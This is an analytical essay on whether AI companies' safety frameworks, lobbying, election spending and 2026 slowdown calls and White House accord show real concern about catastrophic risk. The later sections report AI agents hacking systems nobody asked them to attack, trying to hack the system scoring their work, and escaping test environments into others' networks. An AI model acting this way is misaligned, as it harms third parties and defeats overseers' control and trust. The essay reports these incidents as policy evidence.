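On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to more demanding commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Before a summit in France the following February, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks and setting thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

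A company that meant this was accepting a potentially enormous cost. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, much as DuPont in 1975 left itself to decide which research was credible. The companies also said their approaches to all these points "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly, so a signer could drop even the promise to stop.

Some of the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework had already done so. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the summit. For these three, the promise is weak evidence of any new intention.

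The deadline for the promise was 10 February 2025. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports the grades a watchdog group gave the signers. Six had publicly met every component of the promise and ten had not, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

These grades don't directly show who published on time, because a company could publish a framework and still leave out part of what it had promised. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten of the original 16 companies had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute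 in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that qualified. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Of four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not.

A company's failure to publish a framework is clearer evidence of a broken promise than a low score on the White House commitments, because a promise to publish can't be kept in private. It is still better evidence of how seriously the company took the promise than of how dangerous it thought AI was, since some of these companies may have considered their models too weak to pose severe risks.

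### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. They work for SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

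Much of the problem is vague wording. Companies often write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Such promises commit them to almost nothing. As with the White House scores, a company may do more in private than it puts in writing.

The frameworks are especially weak on loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction, which is one of the main ways people expect AI to cause extinction. The median score for measures against it was 6%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had all signed the extinction statement, mostly described goals or research rather than safeguards ready for use. This would be expected if the leaders didn't take the danger seriously, but also if they did and nobody knew how to prevent it. Stelling and colleagues accept that the problem remains unsolved. Research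 budgets would be better evidence of the leaders' beliefs than these documents.

### Revising the promises

Three companies have since loosened their frameworks in ways that outsiders could document.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testers will test its safeguards (February 2025) | It "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications (August 2025) |
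| Google DeepMind | AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–24 rate, crosses a threshold | The threshold no longer has a number |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for what competitors do | It may weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |
| Anthropic | It will pause if it can't put adequate safeguards in place (September 2023) | It no longer promises to pause alone (February 2026) |

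xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. The timing is suspicious, because Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI also released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised. These actions are good evidence that xAI did not want its own rules to constrain it. They are weaker evidence that its leaders saw no danger, since worried leaders who were trying to catch up might have done the same.

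Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI or Google DeepMind, though they acknowledge that some may have affected only the public document. But both companies had promised in Seoul to publish their reasons. Failing to give any is a clearer breach than weakening the rules, because the Seoul text allowed companies to weaken them.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) said it restructured the policy because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It now publishes one list of what it will do regardless of others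 and another of what the whole industry should do. Its more ambitious targets are public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and it will grade itself on them. It had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026.

An executive was blunter, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless.

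That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept part of the policy. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it says it takes such precautions even when it isn't sure that a model has crossed the threshold. But by its own account those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Its 2023 promise to pause would have been expensive to keep, and it withdrew that promise before it fell due. The promise therefore looks much less like a costly signal now than it did at the time.

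The withdrawal doesn't show that Anthropic's directors had stopped worrying, since in a race even worried directors have little reason to stop alone. Anthropic's statement about biological risk in the same document is more informative. The company says its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", though it can't make a strong argument that they are high either. This is better evidence of what the company believes than a sentence about extinction that hundreds of people could sign, because it is a specific claim about Anthropic's own product that outside experts could test and that might put off customers.

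New laws will make future frameworks harder to interpret. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a legal reason both to keep their promises and to word them vaguely, however worried their directors are.

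## AI lobbying and election money compared with public positions

A company that calls for strict rules in public can ask lawmakers for weaker ones in a private meeting. US law requires companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies to file a public report every quarter, and it requires political committees to disclose most of their donors and spending. These records show where AI companies spend political money but rarely what they asked for, so an observer has to read them alongside letters, testimony and bills.

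### What a lobbying report contains

A company's federal lobbying report gives its total spending for the quarter, the subjects it raised, the lobbyists' names and the parts of government they contacted. Companies must list bill numbers where practical, but they don't have to state which side they took. The reports don't cover work on state bills or what a trade association does with a member's dues. Bloomberg Government lists OpenAI and Apple as partner companies of the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group that opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. The group says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI wanted the group to make the arguments its money paid for.

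The report that Anthropic (2026) filed for January to March is more detailed than many.

| Entry | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses of $1,560,000 | Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $6 million a year | How much went on any one subject |
| Three areas: computers, science and defense | It had business with the military | Which area mattered most, since the lists for computers and science are identical |
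| "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" | It discussed rules for AI | Which rules, and whether it wanted more or fewer |
| The AI OVERWATCH Act, on export controls and "model distillation" (training one model on another's answers) | It discussed a particular bill | Whether it wanted the bill passed, changed or stopped |
| Defense bills and the Pentagon's "acceptable use policy" | It took its dispute with the Pentagon to Congress | What wording it asked for |
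| Seven lobbyists, three of them new | It was hiring people with experience in Congress and the White House | Whom each of them met |
| House, Senate and White House | It lobbied both branches | Which members and officials |

The entry closest to catastrophic risk is also the vaguest. A company could write "legislation, regulations and standards" whether it was asking Congress to require safety tests or to forbid them. Where the report names a bill, a reader can look up the company's public statements on it, but the position then comes from those statements, and the report shows only that the company paid someone to discuss the subject. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, is even less specific. Under computers, it lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright, but no bill.

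Changes in lobbying subjects from one quarter to the next can be more useful. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, among other subjects, from April to June, and its lobbyists met officials from the Commerce Department and the White House. By the third quarter, AI companies were lobbying about antitrust law, according to the headline of Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). A new subject shows that a company has decided to ask the government for something, so observers know where to look.

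### How much they spend

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) totals the reports for the first quarter of 2026, and the advocacy group Tech Oversight lists its figures side by side. For the other quarters in the table, Meta's figures come from Gold, Google's and Microsoft's from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the rest from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

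| Company | January–March 2026 | Another quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.9 million (July–September 2026) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1 million | $3.6 million (July–September 2025) |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2 million (July–September 2025) |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million (April–June 2026) |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million (April–June 2026) |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million (April–June 2026) |

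*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published on 21 October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined. That is 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The 22% rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own totals, as Stan gives them, add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may also have counted the reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients. A company's own total should already include those fees, so adding the two can count the same money twice. Spending is clearly rising on either count, but totals from different groups shouldn't be compared.

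The amounts are also poor evidence of what anyone believes, because lobbying is cheap for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. If a law would cut such a company's value by 1%, or $10 billion, spending $2 million against it pays off if it lowers the law's chance of passing by 0.02 percentage points. Directors would spend the money whether or not they feared their product. Meta's larger total partly reflects other concerns, since Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found that it also lobbied on privacy, encryption and children's safety online.

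Critics often treat the spending itself as contradicting the firms' public positions. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, and sets this beside a statement signed by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. But a count of lobbyists doesn't show what they asked for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is not true of Anthropic, which has given tens of millions of dollars to a group that wants more regulation.

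### Licensing in Washington and lighter rules in Brussels

The best-known gap between an AI company's public statements and its lobbying dates from 2023. On 16 May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. The following month, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI had argued in a 2022 paper that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties.

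OpenAI wrote that paper months before Altman testified, and it was about a much weaker model than the ones he wanted to license. Someone who feared future systems could consistently think that a text generator from 2020 should not face the same rules as medical software. A less friendly reading is that OpenAI was resisting a European law that was close to passing and would soon bind it, while supporting American licensing that was unlikely to be enacted.

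OpenAI's later conduct helps decide between these readings. In July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers severe risks and which Meta refused to sign. This fits the friendlier reading, though the underlying duties would have applied to OpenAI anyway. But in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval like Europe's, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, but a license is a form of prior approval, so Altman had at least become much less keen on the idea. In June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the company, OpenAI backed and helped with an executive order under which companies can voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release.

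OpenAI's support for licensing faded once a government might have acted on it, so Altman's 2023 testimony is weak evidence that he was worried about AI. This doesn't show that he thought AI was safe, then or later. He may have decided that a slow regulator would let China take the lead.

### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, so companies had to take positions on a law that might bind them.

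OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August. He argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision and that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta objected that it would make developers liable for what others did with their models, which would discourage them from giving models away.

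In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers made changes, including dropping the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers made many of these changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered, called for the bill to pass. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

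A company can oppose a safety bill because the bill is flawed. Rules written before anyone knows which tests work could waste effort or lock in the wrong methods. But a company that wants no rules at all will also object to details. The two should be easier to tell apart once lawmakers fix those details, because a sincere critic will then become more supportive instead of finding new faults. Anthropic became more supportive of a bill after lawmakers amended it. The changes it had requested also made the bill weaker and less expensive to comply with, but they were specific, and Anthropic had stated its conditions for support in advance.

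OpenAI's objection could not be tested this way, since no amendment could turn a state bill into a federal one. Opposition was also so common that it was weak evidence of whether a company was worried. Suppose, for illustration, that half of worried companies and 80% of unworried ones would have opposed SB 1047. An observer who started with even odds that a company was worried should lower the chance to 38% if the company opposed the bill and raise it to 71% if the company supported it.

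Staff did not always share their company's position on the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. They were further from the decision than the executives, but also had less to gain from a veto.

### Weaker laws and the argument for federal rules

The following year's bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its requirements to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but left out the outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI had written to him in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had made equivalent commitments to the federal government or under the European code. After he signed, Meta called the law a positive step. In December New York's governor,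 Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it while asking for a national standard.

The companies resisted less as the laws became easier to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, so a law that required one changed little for them. Supporting such a law shows a little more about a company's beliefs than publishing a framework voluntarily, because a company can rewrite its own policy but not a statute.

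Companies that resist state laws usually argue that fifty sets of rules would be slow, costly and contradictory. This complaint is reasonable. If uniform rules are all a company wants, it should accept a federal law as strict as the state laws it would replace. A company that wants no rules will ask Congress to block the state laws first and write the federal standard later, if ever.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned most state regulation of AI for ten years without setting a federal safety standard. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate to adopt the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. A preference for federal rules does not easily explain support for the ban, although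 some supporters may have thought Congress would act only once the states could not.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House is also hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter. OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state laws in return for working with the federal government voluntarily. A voluntary partnership would not replace the audits and lawsuits in SB 1047. This suggests that in 2024 OpenAI cared more about avoiding a binding law than about which government wrote it. However, a new president took office between the letter and the proposal, and companies often ask for what an administration is likely to grant.

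### Asking for permission to slow down together

In 2026, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could appear to break that rule, whatever its purpose. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition.

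Companies that agree to slow down together face a real legal risk. On 21 September, nine days after the heads of the leading companies publicly backed a slowdown, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that the four had coordinated at the expense of paying subscribers. Companies that lose such cases owe three times the damage. If subscribers could prove a loss of $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion, and even a 10% chance of losing would mean an expected loss of $600 million. Directors who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would want legal protection before agreeing to one.

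A company's request for an antitrust exemption is, on its own, very weak evidence that it is worried about AI risk, because directors who wanted a cartel would want an exemption too. It could let companies delay expensive training runs, compare plans and keep prices up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture the regulations because they are the "father" of them.

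Lawyers also disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already separate narrow safety cooperation from collusion. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and a 1984 law limits the damages for joint research that companies have registered with the government. But a favorable review doesn't stop subscribers from suing, and an agreement to delay products is not joint research. The companies therefore have a plausible case that current law is not enough for a slowdown, as opposed to shared safety tests.

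The terms companies will accept for an exemption should be better evidence of their motives than the request itself. An exemption could cover only named safety measures, require government officials to attend meetings, forbid discussion of prices or customers, admit smaller developers and expire after two years. A company that wanted only to slow down safely would lose little under these conditions, but one that wanted to weaken competition would lose most of the benefit. Asking for a broad exemption counts somewhat against the companies, though people negotiating with a government often begin by asking for too much.

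### Company money and personal money in the 2026 elections

Observers can learn more about policy from election spending than from lobbying reports, because the groups that spend the money choose candidates openly. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. That total includes money from both companies and individuals, and from supporters of both strict and light rules, so it doesn't measure the industry's view.

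| Recipient | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI investors | Planned to spend $125 million in 2026 |
| Public First Action, which supports safety rules | Anthropic, from company funds | $40 million in two gifts |
| The Public First network of super PACs | Among others, Amodei personally | $1 million from Amodei |
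| AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties | Anthropic's employees, voluntarily | At most $5,000 each per year |
| Committees for state elections, such as the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta, from company funds | Varies by state |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes the plan for Leading the Future and Anthropic's first gift. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes the rules for AnthroPAC. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July.

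Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future show what Brockman wants, although people often call the group "OpenAI's super PAC". He helps to direct OpenAI, but its other leaders may disagree with him. Anthropic's gifts needed the company's approval, so they are better evidence of an agreed policy. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the recipient of Anthropic's money as a nonprofit and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections, whereas Earle calls it a super PAC. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if the group would have spent $5 million on policy campaigns anyway, Anthropic's money can pay for those and free $5 million from other donors for elections.

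The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by mid-February a super PAC backed by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him. The networks eventually spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries, Sledge found. Bores lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

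Leading the Future spent millions to keep Bores out of Congress, where he could have worked on a national law. Its supporters can say that they oppose a patchwork of state laws and want Congress to decide, but the spending suggests that the donors also objected to the kind of rules he favored. OpenAI had welcomed the law he sponsored, while its president helped fund the group opposing him. An outsider can't tell from this which position the rest of OpenAI's leadership preferred.

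Anthropic's spending also has a self-interested explanation. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle. This is less convincing as a motive to crush start-ups, because SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law could still hurt a large rival with fewer safety staff. Anthropic would give stronger evidence that it is worried about risk if it backed a rule that burdened it more than its competitors, such as a limit that applied only to the company with the most capable model. The $40 million is about 0.004% of a trillion-dollar valuation, although the gifts may also have lost the company goodwill among politicians who want light regulation.

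After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that the largest network was spending mostly in safe seats. Campaign-finance experts he interviewed thought the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. This caution makes the November 2026 election results a poor test of the industry's influence. If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its money, about 38 will win even if the money has no effect.

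## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the White House accord

While AI companies and their leaders were spending money on the 2026 elections, many people inside those companies were asking for the means to slow AI down. More than a thousand employees signed a statement in July, and several chief executives called for a slowdown in September. At the end of that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House that promised safety checks but did not commit them to slowing down.

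### From July to the end of September

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", eventually had 1,171 signers. It says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It also says that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks only for US support in developing the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Someone who opposed slowing down in 2026 could have signed it if they thought the option might be useful later.

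Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about six weeks later, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay. Amodei thought AI development now had to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day.

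On 29 September President Trump, several Cabinet members and the Speaker of the House met AI executives at the White House, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Altman was speaking at an OpenAI product launch that day, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

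### What Amodei promised for Anthropic

Amodei proposed three steps, but when he published the essay only embedded evaluators committed anyone to anything.

| Part of the essay | Who has to act | What outsiders can check | Cost to Anthropic of not following through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic alone | Whether the evaluators have the access it promised | Embarrassment, since the evaluators could complain |
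| Other frontier companies must accept evaluators too | Governments | Whether a law passes | None |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed | Rival companies, with government support | Nothing until they agree on a limit | None |
| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | Governments | Very little so far, because verification is difficult | None |

Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as people from METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Banks have to accept those supervisors, but Anthropic made its promise voluntarily and could withdraw it. The promise still has some value as a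 signal, because keeping it means giving continued access to people who may find something embarrassing, and reporters would notice if Anthropic stopped.

The essay's main demand, that companies slow down, doesn't bind Anthropic, because Amodei didn't say what rate of progress would be too fast. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that progress "will still seem fast". Anthropic could therefore release a better model every month without contradicting him. Worried directors in a race have good reason not to promise to slow down alone, but directors who aren't worried would be just as comfortable with a demand this vague.

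### What six companies promised at the White House

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", and the companies also agreed to keep meeting.

| Promise | Who has to act | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Controls against hacking and against biological and chemical threats | The company | Very little, unless an incident exposes a failure |
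| An internal team that makes sure the controls work | The company | Whether the team exists, but not how much power it has |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The company and the auditor it picks | The auditor's name, and its findings if the company publishes them |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | The board | Who sits on the committee, if the company discloses it |
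| Regular meetings to update safety standards | All the companies | Any standards they publish |

The signers also wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, which does not commit them to supporting any particular law.

A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that lied about having an auditor might still face action from the commission or a lawsuit, but one that hired a lenient auditor probably wouldn't.

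The audits are also weaker than they sound. An auditor would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a company builds a monitor to catch 60% of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and it does catch 60%, the auditor could truthfully approve it even though 40% of attempts get past. Outside certification of chemical plants had the same weakness. The accord also contains no risk thresholds, although companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to set them and not to develop or deploy models that would exceed them.

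The board committee may be the most useful part for learning what a company believed. In the tobacco case, the judge had to infer what executives knew from memos that might never have reached them. If a committee of directors regularly receives reports on an AI company's failures, its members will find it hard to claim later that nobody told them. A company that expects bad news might therefore prefer an auditor who puts little in writing.

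Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard center on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between companies would reduce the risk.

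The accord is almost no evidence of what its signers believe, because Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang all signed it despite having disagreed in public. Earlier examples of pooling relied on guesses about who would sign. Here, Amodei was the best-known advocate of a slowdown, Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated one that same month, and Huang had once compared AI to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

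Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The joint text came just 17 days after he called for a slowdown, and it did not include one. David Sacks, who had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves, was now satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Alarm or advantage

The simplest explanation for the September calls is that the summer's incidents frightened people. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments. Several leaders spoke up soon after seeing this new evidence, as would be expected if it had changed their minds.

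Basu noted that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the summer's hacking, and that executives had dismissed their concerns. Executives who were already very worried would probably have acted on those warnings, so if OpenAI's leaders were alarmed in September, their alarm was probably new. But the incidents had also brought a class-action lawsuit and more pressure for regulation, which gave leaders a new reason to sound alarmed even if they weren't.

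Sacks's explanation was regulatory capture, and parts of Amodei's essay support it. Amodei wanted governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A team of evaluators is a smaller expense, relative to size, for a company worth nearly $1 trillion than for a challenger. But his proposed rule would apply only to frontier companies, so it would not hurt most start-ups.

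The design of a slowdown could matter more to competitors than the cost of evaluators. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some test, its rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. If both must slow to 4 points a month, the leader stays 20 points ahead. If they agree on a ceiling of 110, the leader reaches it after one month and the rival catches up two months later. The leader therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the limit on speed, and the rival has one to prefer the ceiling, whatever either thinks about the danger. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress. A company that expected to stay ahead would want that, but so would someone who thought safety research needed time to keep up.

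A company that wants to use regulation against its rivals gains only if the regulation passes. In September Trump opposed federal AI legislation and Congress was deadlocked, as Duball reported, so this strategy was unlikely to work. Companies could still have had another selfish motive, which is wanting to look responsible. Asking for a law can improve a company's reputation even if the law never passes, and the company then avoids the cost of complying.

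In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He tells them to let the companies they turned down know this, so that those companies will copy the practice. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, and it may be one. But the recruits' reasons for joining also suggest that a reputation for worrying about risk helps Anthropic hire scarce talent. The separating condition compares an act's cost with what a company gains from it, so this hiring benefit means Anthropic's safety promises have to be more costly before they reveal much about its beliefs.

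The coming share offerings gave Anthropic and OpenAI further reasons to think about their image. Investors might pay more for a company that looks careful, and dramatic warnings could make the technology seem valuable. But investors might also worry about a product that its maker wants to slow down, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. Anthropic repeated the warning about catastrophe in its draft prospectus for prospective investors. What the companies say after selling their shares will be a better test of whether their leaders believe the warnings. If the warnings were meant to raise the share price, they should fade, but leaders who believe them would have no reason to stop unless new evidence reassures them.

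Sacks's dare was easy to understand but not a very fair test of whether companies were worried. Suppose only 10% of worried companies would slow down alone, because the rest expect their rivals to carry on, and 1% of unworried companies would do so for other reasons. If a company did slow down alone, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and an observer who started at even odds should become 91% confident that it was worried. If it didn't, the ratio would be 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, and the observer's confidence should fall only from 50% to 48%. Companies that refuse the dare therefore reveal almost nothing about whether they are worried, though they also pass up a chance to prove their critics wrong.

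### OpenAI's pause and its delayed share offering

OpenAI paused some work unilaterally. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that the company had announced an earlier two-week pause in August, which covered some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

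The September pause is better evidence of OpenAI's beliefs about risk than an endorsement on social media, because the company lost 11 days of work on its most important models during a race. But a company can be afraid of lawsuits and government investigations without being afraid of extinction. A model that got onto the internet could hack someone else, as OpenAI's agents had already done, and directors who cared only about OpenAI being blamed would also have stopped to fix the problem. The August pause came before Amodei's essay, which suggests that OpenAI was responding to its own incidents and not to the campaign for pacing.

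The pause didn't affect what OpenAI sold. On 29 September, while it was still in force, the company launched a set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. The launch was consistent with the pause, since finished models carry different risks from one in training, but it means OpenAI gave up less than "pause" might suggest.

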